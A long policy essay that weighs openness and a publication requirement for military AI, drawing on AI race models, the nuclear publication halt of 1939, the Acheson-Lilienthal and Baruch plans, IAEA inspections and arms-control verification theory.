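Openness about goals can weaken developers' reasons to race. A developer that expects to share in a rival's success loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. Bostrom mentions joint research ventures and developers owning shares in each other as ways to align their interests. But openness helps in this way only if other people find the goals attractive. A ministry that announced a plan for military dominance would give its rivals more reason to race.

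Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It lets people fund research on controlling AI before they need it and lets a government see when to take over a private project, but it also shows rivals how close they are to one another. By Bostrom's reasoning, openness about source code and scientific methods does more harm, because it narrows the gap between rivals and gives the public little extra foresight.

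The risk of publishing methods can depend on timing. If the most dangerous AI is still far off, rivals will have learned today's secrets anyway by the time it arrives, so publishing them now adds little risk. A developer could then start open and become secretive later. However, one reason for openness was that it would commit developers to sharing the benefits of AI, and a developer that can return to secrecy whenever it likes has not made that commitment. A permanent publication requirement would be a firmer commitment, but it would still apply during the last stage of a race, when Bostrom thinks openness about methods is most dangerous.

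Shared methods would also favour whoever has the most chips. Bostrom notes that this would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and power. A publication requirement for military AI could therefore help a state with a large lead in computing and hurt one that relied on better ideas.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models what happens when competitors know one another's capabilities. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works as intended with probability s and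 otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The maximum μ represents the importance of skill. When μ is large, a weak team can seldom win by skipping precautions. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing its own safety level alone.

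The teams can be in one of three positions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own (private information); or every team knows every team's (public information).

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, μ is 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0. With public information, the leader knows that it is 0.2 ahead. If it chooses a safety level of 0.2, its score is 1.0, which the other team could match only by taking no precautions. If the leader chose 0.3, its score would fall to 0.9, and the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. Since losing is worth nothing to the other team, it would take even that slim chance of success. The leader therefore goes no higher than 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

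This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' general formula, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4. To win, the other team would have to set its safety level just below 0.2, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. The leader's success is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, to the other team, so the other team has no reason to overtake.

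With private information and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its own capability. The stronger team chooses 0.6 and wins, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the teams knew nothing about either team's capability, each would see an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly would improve a team's odds too little to justify the extra danger, so both would choose complete safety. For this pair of teams, the risk therefore rises from 0% with no information to 40% with private information and 80% with public information.

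Other pairs give a different order. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6, a leader with public information could afford complete safety, while a leader with private information would choose 0.9 and run a 10% risk. To compare the information conditions fairly, it is necessary to average over all the possible pairs. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these averages for two teams:

| Importance of skill and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
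|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, public information is the most dangerous because a close race is enough to make the leader reckless. With private information, a team takes large risks only if its own capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. In the last row, skill and enmity matter less, and public information is safer than private. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing when the importance of skill and the level of enmity are both low, and more secrecy when either is high, though they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

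Extra teams usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. Publishing methods could therefore increase the risk by bringing more teams into the race.

Several features of the model weaken it as an argument against a publication requirement. It is safest when teams do not know their own capabilities, which is unrealistic because a military laboratory can test its systems and get a fair idea of what they can do. The realistic comparison is between private and public information, which differ by about 8 percentage points in the first row. The model also leaves out the main benefits of openness, since it includes no outsiders who notice mistakes and no safety research that teams could share. Public information in the model means that each team's capability is known, which corresponds to publishing test scores. Publishing methods would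 also shrink a team's lead, and in this model a smaller known lead means less safety.

### What luck and repeated choices change

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. The race's "decisiveness" is how much a lead matters. At a decisiveness of 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time. This rises to 77% at a decisiveness of 6 and 98% at 20. As decisiveness increases without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

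Luck can reverse the finding that public information is more dangerous than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a case with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. Public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, where luck matters more, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, skipping precautions does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so two states that know they are close in capability quickly become careful. With private information, a weak state keeps taking risks because it assumes it is behind, and luck sometimes lets it win.

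The case against public information is also fairly weak in this example. When luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public. To justify secrecy on these grounds, a ministry would have to show that its race was decisive and that both skill and enmity were high.

The decisiveness of military AI development is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when a technology builds on an existing one. More chips and data have improved AI models fairly reliably, which suggests high decisiveness, but nobody can schedule the discovery of a better learning method. Decisiveness can also change. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results.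 By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work and had increased their spending to match.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Khrushchev's unverified boast made the race worse, and credible disclosure might have prevented part of it. A ministry could have the same effect as Khrushchev under a publication requirement if it exaggerated its results to frighten a rival.

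The paper's example of harmful publicity is the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. It revealed a close race, and the United States revived a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons secretly from the 1970s without setting off a regional race. Openness can also help, since most states that openly lack nuclear weapons have accepted inspections in return for peaceful technology. Each case fits one of the model's four combinations of secrecy and distance between rivals, but the paper chose them as illustrations, so they do not test the model. South Africa's secrecy also left the world with another nuclear-armed state, a harm that the comparison leaves out.

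Military AI may be more dangerous than the basic version of the model implies, because two armies would probably both test and field their systems, so the loser can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises when safety depends on both sides, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. They also report a result by Stafford and others that a larger gap between rivals raises the risk if enmity is high. If so, Bostrom's hope that a long lead leaves room for safety may not hold between bitter enemies.

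Rival states that are less hostile to each other might be more cautious. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technology, a state that is behind will hold off on deploying it unless it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Publishing methods could help that state catch up, which would remove its reason to wait.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a deal in which the leading state shares some technical discoveries and the state behind it agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The deal can hold without an outside authority to enforce it, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states. A general duty to publish could undermine such a deal, because the leader would already have given away the discoveries it could have offered.

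States can also change their behaviour as a race goes on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Companies that are level can both pause if they have not gone too far beyond that point, but this restraint is fragile because they can also end up racing, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

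Restraint of this kind seems to require openness about capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that two companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. The likely reason is that neither can tell whether the other has slowed down. This supports disclosure between rivals, but not necessarily to the public.

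### Who stays in the race

The models above take the competitors as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) ask which teams would compete when every team pays for research but only the winner gets a prize. Each team has a maximum chance of success (a), a unit cost of research (c) and a level of technical difficulty (b), and its competition score is a/c − b. Teams try to maximise their chance of winning without expecting to lose money.

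Suppose both teams have a unit cost of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0.2, but the first could reach an 80% chance of success and the second only 60%. Their competition scores are 1.4 and 1.0. The first team invests 1.4 and has a 70% chance of winning. The second team stays out because even a small investment would cost more than it could expect to win. In general, only the teams with the highest score compete. Naudé and Dimitri find this reassuring because they expect fewer competitors to mean less danger.

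Publishing methods could undo that result. If the second team learned enough from the first to reach the same competition score, both could invest. Naudé and Dimitri do not analyse this case, but it follows from their formula and supports Bostrom's worry about extra competitors.

The model's reassuring result applies poorly to armed forces, however. In the model, teams compete only if they expect to cover their costs, so weaker ones drop out. A defence ministry does not have to make a profit, and a government that fears its rival may fund a programme that has little chance of winning. The model also leaves out the choice between speed and safety, so it can help predict who might race but not how carefully.

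Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing unsafe AI and using public procurement to steer development. A tax would have little effect on a ministry, but procurement is relevant because the government is the customer. A ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the contractor allowed outside tests. This would give reviewers some access without requiring the contractor to publish its methods.

### Would rivals race as hard anyway?

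Kokotajlo once accepted much of the case against openness, thinking that announcing progress would make rivals speed up and that the most reckless of them might win. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a developer announces, and that only an international agreement could slow them down. If he is right, publishing capabilities has little effect on the race, and its other benefits come with almost no downside. He says he is not confident in this view, and he does not test it.

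The evidence suggests that rivals can often speed up. The United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik, and by the mid-1960s it was spending more than 4% of the federal budget on NASA. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had done. A simple game is weak evidence about governments, but the results fit the view that news of a rival's lead can change behaviour.

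Secrecy can also make people race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The American missile programme likewise grew out of an exaggerated fear. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing also promotes secrecy. Evidence that secretive states raced hard would therefore not show that secrecy caused the racing.

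A published method could make rivals more productive even if they already work as hard as possible. Kokotajlo's reply therefore defends openness about capabilities and safety better than openness about methods. His recommendations partly reflect this, since he wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and scientists to study them, while the weights stay protected. The AI Futures Project's plan to publish almost all algorithms needs a stronger defence, and it relies on limiting how many new algorithms anyone develops.

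Kokotajlo also replies that foreign spies will learn the important facts anyway. His example is the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to learn what American developers are doing even if the American public does not. Secrecy would then fail to hide a project from its main rival while still hiding it from the people who might correct its mistakes.

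The Soviet case also shows that secrets can be worth keeping for a time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme a year or two, so it gave Soviet scientists useful information they did not already have. Spies have also missed a great deal. American intelligence badly overestimated the Soviet missile force, and foreign governments did not realise how far South Africa's bomb programme had advanced. A ministry should not assume that its rivals know everything, especially if they are smaller states or armed groups with weaker intelligence services. But when it asks to keep a result secret, it should have to say whether its main rival probably knows already, because if so, the secrecy mostly keeps the result from the country's own legislature and public.

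## The nuclear record: plans for international control, declarations and inspections

Physicists first tried to keep nuclear research from a rival government in 1939, before their own governments had asked them to. In 1946, diplomats were debating whether one international body should own every plant that could make material for bombs. The inspectors who eventually started work had much weaker powers than that body would have had, but writers on AI often treat them as the model for an oversight body.

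### The publication halt of 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 news spread that German chemists had split the uranium atom with neutrons. If each split released more neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their measurements of the extra neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not agree and published its results in March and April. The Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

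A second attempt, in 1940, relied on the journals. Two physicists at Berkeley had published their discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists complained that publishing such work could help Germany. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee could advise authors to wait, and they generally did, though they had no legal duty to. The journals recorded when a paper arrived and could print it after the war, so its authors kept their claim to the discovery.

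Breit's committee closely resembles an exemption procedure, because scientists normally published and a body outside the laboratory chose which results to withhold. The episode shows that scientists can run such a procedure at short notice. But the scientists submitting papers mostly wanted secrecy as much as the committee did, so it doesn't show that a committee of scientists could refuse a defence ministry that wanted to keep something secret.

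The halt in publication hid some useful results. Fermi's group had found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, but did not publish the finding. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that it was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German programme, which had many other problems. The halt also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

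### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the Allied bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He expected an arms race after the war. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he raised the danger with Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, without explaining how to make a bomb, so that the three countries could discuss controls before anyone had used one. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project, but in September the two leaders decided to keep it secret and to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians.

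Bohr made his case publicly in 1950, in an open letter to the United Nations. He called for an "open world" where everyone had access to information about conditions and scientific work in other countries. Bohr thought that trust could not develop without openness, so the countries with a technical lead should offer it first. Governments generally treated openness as something they might offer once they trusted each other. The letter had little effect on policy, and the Korean War began about two weeks after he published it.

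The openness he argued for was meant to let rivals check each other's intentions, which is a different purpose from publishing AI research so that outsiders can find mistakes. An equal duty to be open would also have required a much bigger change from the Soviet Union than from the United States. The United States already published a great deal about its economy and armed forces, while Stalin's government concealed even routine facts.

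### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out a US position for the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It rejected a treaty in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The committee agreed that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope of security.

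A plant making fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous facilities itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and lead research, eventually including research on explosives. A history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, credits Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling uranium from the mine onwards. Under this system, a country that built its own enrichment plant would be in violation, whatever the plant's stated purpose.

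Leading the research would keep the authority's staff as knowledgeable as the people they were watching. An account by Los Alamos National Laboratory notes the worry that they might otherwise know too little to recognise new threats. This problem is serious for oversight of military AI, because reviewers who only read other people's reports would soon fall behind. But an authority that did its own research would have the same conflict of interest as Forethought's joint project.

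Countries could have continued activities the consultants considered safe, such as medical research. Some of these depended on "denatured" material, which contained an added isotope that made it hard to use in a bomb. After the report became public, people asked how much protection denaturing gave. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened a group of its scientists to assess this, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The line between safe and dangerous activities needed expert review within weeks, even though it concerned a physical substance.

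The plan also covered when the United States would share its secrets. At each stage, it would disclose only what the next step required:

1. During the negotiations, other governments would learn enough to judge whether the plan could work.
2. Once the authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. Before taking over industrial production, it would receive the technical know-how to run the plants.
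4. It would learn how to build a bomb only at the end, when it took charge of research on explosives.

Acheson's committee estimated that the information disclosed in the first stage might save a well-equipped country as much as a year if it could otherwise build a bomb in five. The committee seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could work that fast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years later. Although the officials had estimated the effect of disclosure carefully, they had badly misjudged how far their main rival had come.

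A publication requirement for military AI could use similar stages, with a ministry disclosing more as its rivals did. But the consultants intended most of these disclosures for governments and the authority, and did not propose to publish bomb designs.

### Why the talks failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. Baruch told the UN commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He kept the international authority but added firm punishment for violations and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation to give early warning of a violation, and had not proposed immediate penalties.

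Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and settle the details of control later.

| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
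| American bombs | Production stops at a stage to be decided later | Production stops once controls are working | Every country destroys its bombs within three months |
| Violations | Other countries get a warning and time to respond | Certain punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Scientific knowledge | Disclosed to the authority in stages | Disclosed in stages | Countries exchange it through a committee |

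The two sides disagreed most about who would take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would admit foreign officials and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check that other countries were not making them. The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because most members of the commission sided with the United States. In December 1946 the commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but no scheme could work without Soviet agreement.

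Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had. The plan would probably have failed even without the punishments Baruch added. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that support for international control was sometimes cynical, although some influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly.

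They caution that this is a single historical case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The case is therefore weak evidence that an international AI authority would fail. It does show how hard it is to design a fair sequence when one side is ahead, a problem that MIRI's draft treaty and Forethought's joint project would also face. China would probably find Forethought's solution, an American majority, about as unappealing as Stalin found Baruch's plan.

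The talks dragged on until the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on lessons for AI, contrasts this failure with the weaker agency that governments created in 1957. The essay suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

### What the International Atomic Energy Agency does

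That weaker agency was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Much of its work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five states as having nuclear weapons, and every other member promises not to acquire them and lets the IAEA check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) studies how this checking works and whether an AI treaty could use similar methods. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

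Each government first declares where its nuclear material is and how much each site holds. Site operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves. Inspectors then visit to compare the accounts with what is there. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples to a laboratory. Cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency times its routine inspections to discover a theft before the thief could finish a bomb, usually every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

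Inspectors can detect missing material without measuring everything precisely. If a plant has 100 containers and its operator has secretly taken a little material from 20 of them, inspectors who carefully measure 10 at random have about a 90% chance of choosing at least one of the 20. That is roughly the detection rate the IAEA seeks for the most sensitive materials. If the operator had emptied a single container, the same sample would have only a 10% chance of including it, but inspectors could find the loss by quickly weighing all 100.

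A false declaration can still be useful, because a detailed lie gives inspectors more to check than silence does. Syria bought large quantities of a mineral called barite and told the IAEA that it was for hospital radiation rooms. The shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the remaining deliveries after an air strike destroyed a suspected reactor. A laboratory that had to report its AI research every six months would run a similar risk if it lied, because inspectors could compare its reports with its chip purchases, its electricity bills and what its staff told interviewers.

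The IAEA does not approve or publish weapons research. States without nuclear weapons have promised not to build any, so the agency has no reason to permit it. The five recognised nuclear states do not have to submit their weapons programmes to its inspectors, though they have voluntarily opened some commercial plants to them. The agency also keeps what it learns confidential. A 1998 IAEA report, which Baker cites, found no substantiated case of improper disclosure since 1970.

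An "IAEA for AI" with the same powers would therefore lack most of what a publication requirement needs. It could check whether a country had declared its chips, but it would not rule on a ministry's request to keep a training method secret, and the public would not see the method. If it also copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and other states, the leading military powers would keep their most advanced laboratories outside the system.

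### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Early inspection agreements concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to sites that the inspectors visited. It came close to building a bomb, and other governments learned the extent of the programme in 1991 only because a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

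The negotiators had known they were leaving a gap. Baker collects several explanations from experts, who usually give little evidence for them. The negotiators apparently expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and thought most countries could not build a complete set of nuclear facilities alone. They also considered wide-ranging searches politically unacceptable, and the IAEA had no good way to conduct them. By 1991 at least some of these assumptions were wrong.

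The IAEA first began to use powers it already had, such as asking for the designs of new facilities earlier and testing sites for traces of nuclear material. It then drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that governments can choose to join, and completed the model text in 1997. Governments that join have to declare more of their nuclear industry, including mines and equipment manufacturing, as well as some nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. That is the closest the system comes to a duty to disclose research, but the declaration goes to the IAEA and describes the activity without publishing its results.

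Inspectors can visit these additional sites at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. These samples can reveal uranium enrichment, which scatters tiny particles that inspectors can pick up by wiping a surface with a cloth. If a government cannot allow access to a particular place, it must try to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

As far as Baker could establish, no country under the older agreements had tried to divert enough material for a bomb from an inspected site. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors did not detect under those agreements. The stronger system under the protocol has no known major failure, and the IAEA used it to find uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. Baker warns that this system is nearly untested, because almost no country has pursued a secret weapons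 programme while the protocol was in force.

Even under the stronger system, the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding hidden plants and gets many of its leads from national intelligence agencies. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both kinds of agreement had undeclared activity. An AI oversight body would also depend on outside help, probably more heavily, because computers leave no particles for inspectors to detect.

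### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that governments that fear cheating seldom agree to unrestricted mutual inspections because of a transparency-security tradeoff, in which whatever proves a state's compliance may also expose its weaknesses. The paper models one state that might secretly arm and another that decides whether to accept a deal with it.

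Suppose, as an invented example, that keeping a deal is worth 10 to a state and a collapsed deal is worth 0. Secret arming costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 60. If the attempt fails and nobody notices, the state still has the deal. Without any monitoring, cheating is worth 14 on average: 6 from the chance of a weapon, plus 9 from the chance of still having the deal, minus the cost of 1. That is more than the 10 from complying, so the state will cheat. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 44% chance of detecting a failed attempt.

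If the weapon were worth 90, the inspectors would need a 78% chance of success. If any inspection with more than a 60% chance of success would reveal enough military information to tempt the inspecting state to attack, only the first deal is possible. In the second, no inspection is both thorough enough for one state and safe enough for the other. The more a secret advantage is worth, the harder it is to agree on inspections, which is discouraging for military AI if governments believe it could be decisive.

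Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams. Captured recordings show Iraqi officials discussing whether a new inspection request would endanger the regime.

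American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is hard to test, because the United States might have kept trying to remove Saddam even if inspectors had found no weapons. The case still shows that a ministry that refuses access to an AI overseer may be protecting an unrelated secret, so refusal alone is poor evidence of a violation.

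Governments can sometimes reduce the tradeoff. In the early 1980s the United States wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but eventually realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides later settled for closer monitoring of fewer places. At one Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. A body that grants exemptions should consider the same possibility when a ministry claims that disclosure would endanger national security.

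The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries, but they come from only three settings. Some earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, which Coe and Vaynman regard as partly a result of the tradeoff between transparency and security. Better technology may not solve the problem, because the same satellites and AI tools can be used for both monitoring and spying, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control has been possible when relations were tense as well as when they were good.

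### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control inspections are easiest when a technology's military and civilian versions look different, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and armed forces. Battleships met both conditions. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited them without any inspections, because each ship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard.

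In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this theory to argue for a ban on projects to build superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task. They accept that controls on AI in general are unlikely to work. But they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and to be separate from the rest of the economy until it succeeds. A government could keep its military AI in other buildings, so inspectors would learn little about its weapons.

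They also argue that inspections would not have to be perfect. In their model, each state would rather hold back than race if the other holds back too. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone. If it were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would show restraint, and if it were above 10, restraint would never be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the collapse of democracy. A defence ministry that believed it could control its own system would set the value higher, and inspectors could not easily prove the ministry wrong.

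Vaynman and Volpe are much more pessimistic about AI in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are nearly identical and both are becoming widespread. Inspectors who entered a nuclear power station learned little about a country's army, but inspectors verifying limits on a general-purpose AI model would probably need its algorithms and training data, which could reveal military and commercial secrets.

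Katzke and Futerman discuss one type of giant project, while Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI models generally, so the two positions are partly about different things. But the giant project is unlikely to stay as separate as Katzke and Futerman suppose. The companies closest to building very capable AI sell general-purpose models to the public, and defence contractors adapt such models for military use. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put its Claude model in a top-secret government environment to help assess nuclear risks. A satellite can show that a company has built a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a more dangerous model.

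Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less hardware. Progress on both since 2024 has weakened their case. Their argument that inspectors could monitor the very largest training runs without seeing much else is still reasonable.

That would help little with a publication requirement. To check a limit on hardware, inspectors need to know how many chips a laboratory has and roughly what they are doing, but to check that it has published all its important results, they need to look through the ones it did not publish. They would have to see what the ministry most wants to protect, so the tradeoff is more severe for publication than for a limit on training.

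Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier for inspectors to recognise. A "cartel" of leading governments and companies could require military systems to carry a hidden identifying mark, run on special hardware or produce reasoning that people can check. This works only if cheating brings a small or short-lived advantage. It would also be difficult as militaries use more commercial models.

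### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are relatively rare, give off radiation, and are harder to obtain than a basic bomb design. Inspectors can therefore control weapons by controlling material, even if the knowledge spreads. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Baker notes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the supply of uranium, and estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost very roughly the same as nuclear inspections, or less. He is cautiously optimistic about rules on large training runs, provided that engineers develop secure ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are running.

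He is less optimistic about algorithms and data, which he considers harder to track. A training method has no physical substance, and copying it leaves nothing missing, so inspectors cannot account for it as they would for nuclear material. Knowledge may also be more useful to a rival in AI than it was in 1946. A country that learned the principles of the bomb still had to build an industry to make the material, whereas one that learns a better training method can use it immediately on chips it already owns. Publication therefore puts the publishing country at a greater disadvantage, and a secret method is harder for inspectors to find.

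Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while companies lead AI development. This difference matters less than it may seem, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear power stations, which sets a precedent for international oversight of companies. Private development also makes general progress easier for outsiders to follow. Vaynman and Volpe expect most breakthroughs to become known because companies want publicity and customers, but they warn that this visible commercial work could serve as cover for military projects. Like the early nuclear programmes, a ministry's own laboratory, or a contractor working only for the ministry, would have no commercial reason to reveal anything.

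The pace of AI progress is a more serious problem. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, as governments became used to being inspected. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared sites, and gained wider access to undeclared ones only after its failure in Iraq. The model Additional Protocol took six years to complete. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI's staff cite, the number of operations needed to train an AI of a given capability would fall by a factor of about 700 in that time.

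Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also doubt that slow negotiations can keep up with AI. They want AI researchers to work with arms-control specialists on new verification methods, and in the meantime they favour measures that increase transparency without setting limits. Regular declarations about military AI would fit this approach and give governments some practice at disclosure before anyone asked for inspections. However, Iraq's secret nuclear programme shows the danger of mistaking a limited system for a complete one.

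Nuclear arms agreements also deal with things that people can count. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors needed to know only how many warheads a missile carried, so they counted them under a soft cover that hid their design. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers can test a model, but they cannot yet examine its internal workings and reach a conclusion that experts would generally accept. Two laboratories with the same number of chips may also have models of very different ability.

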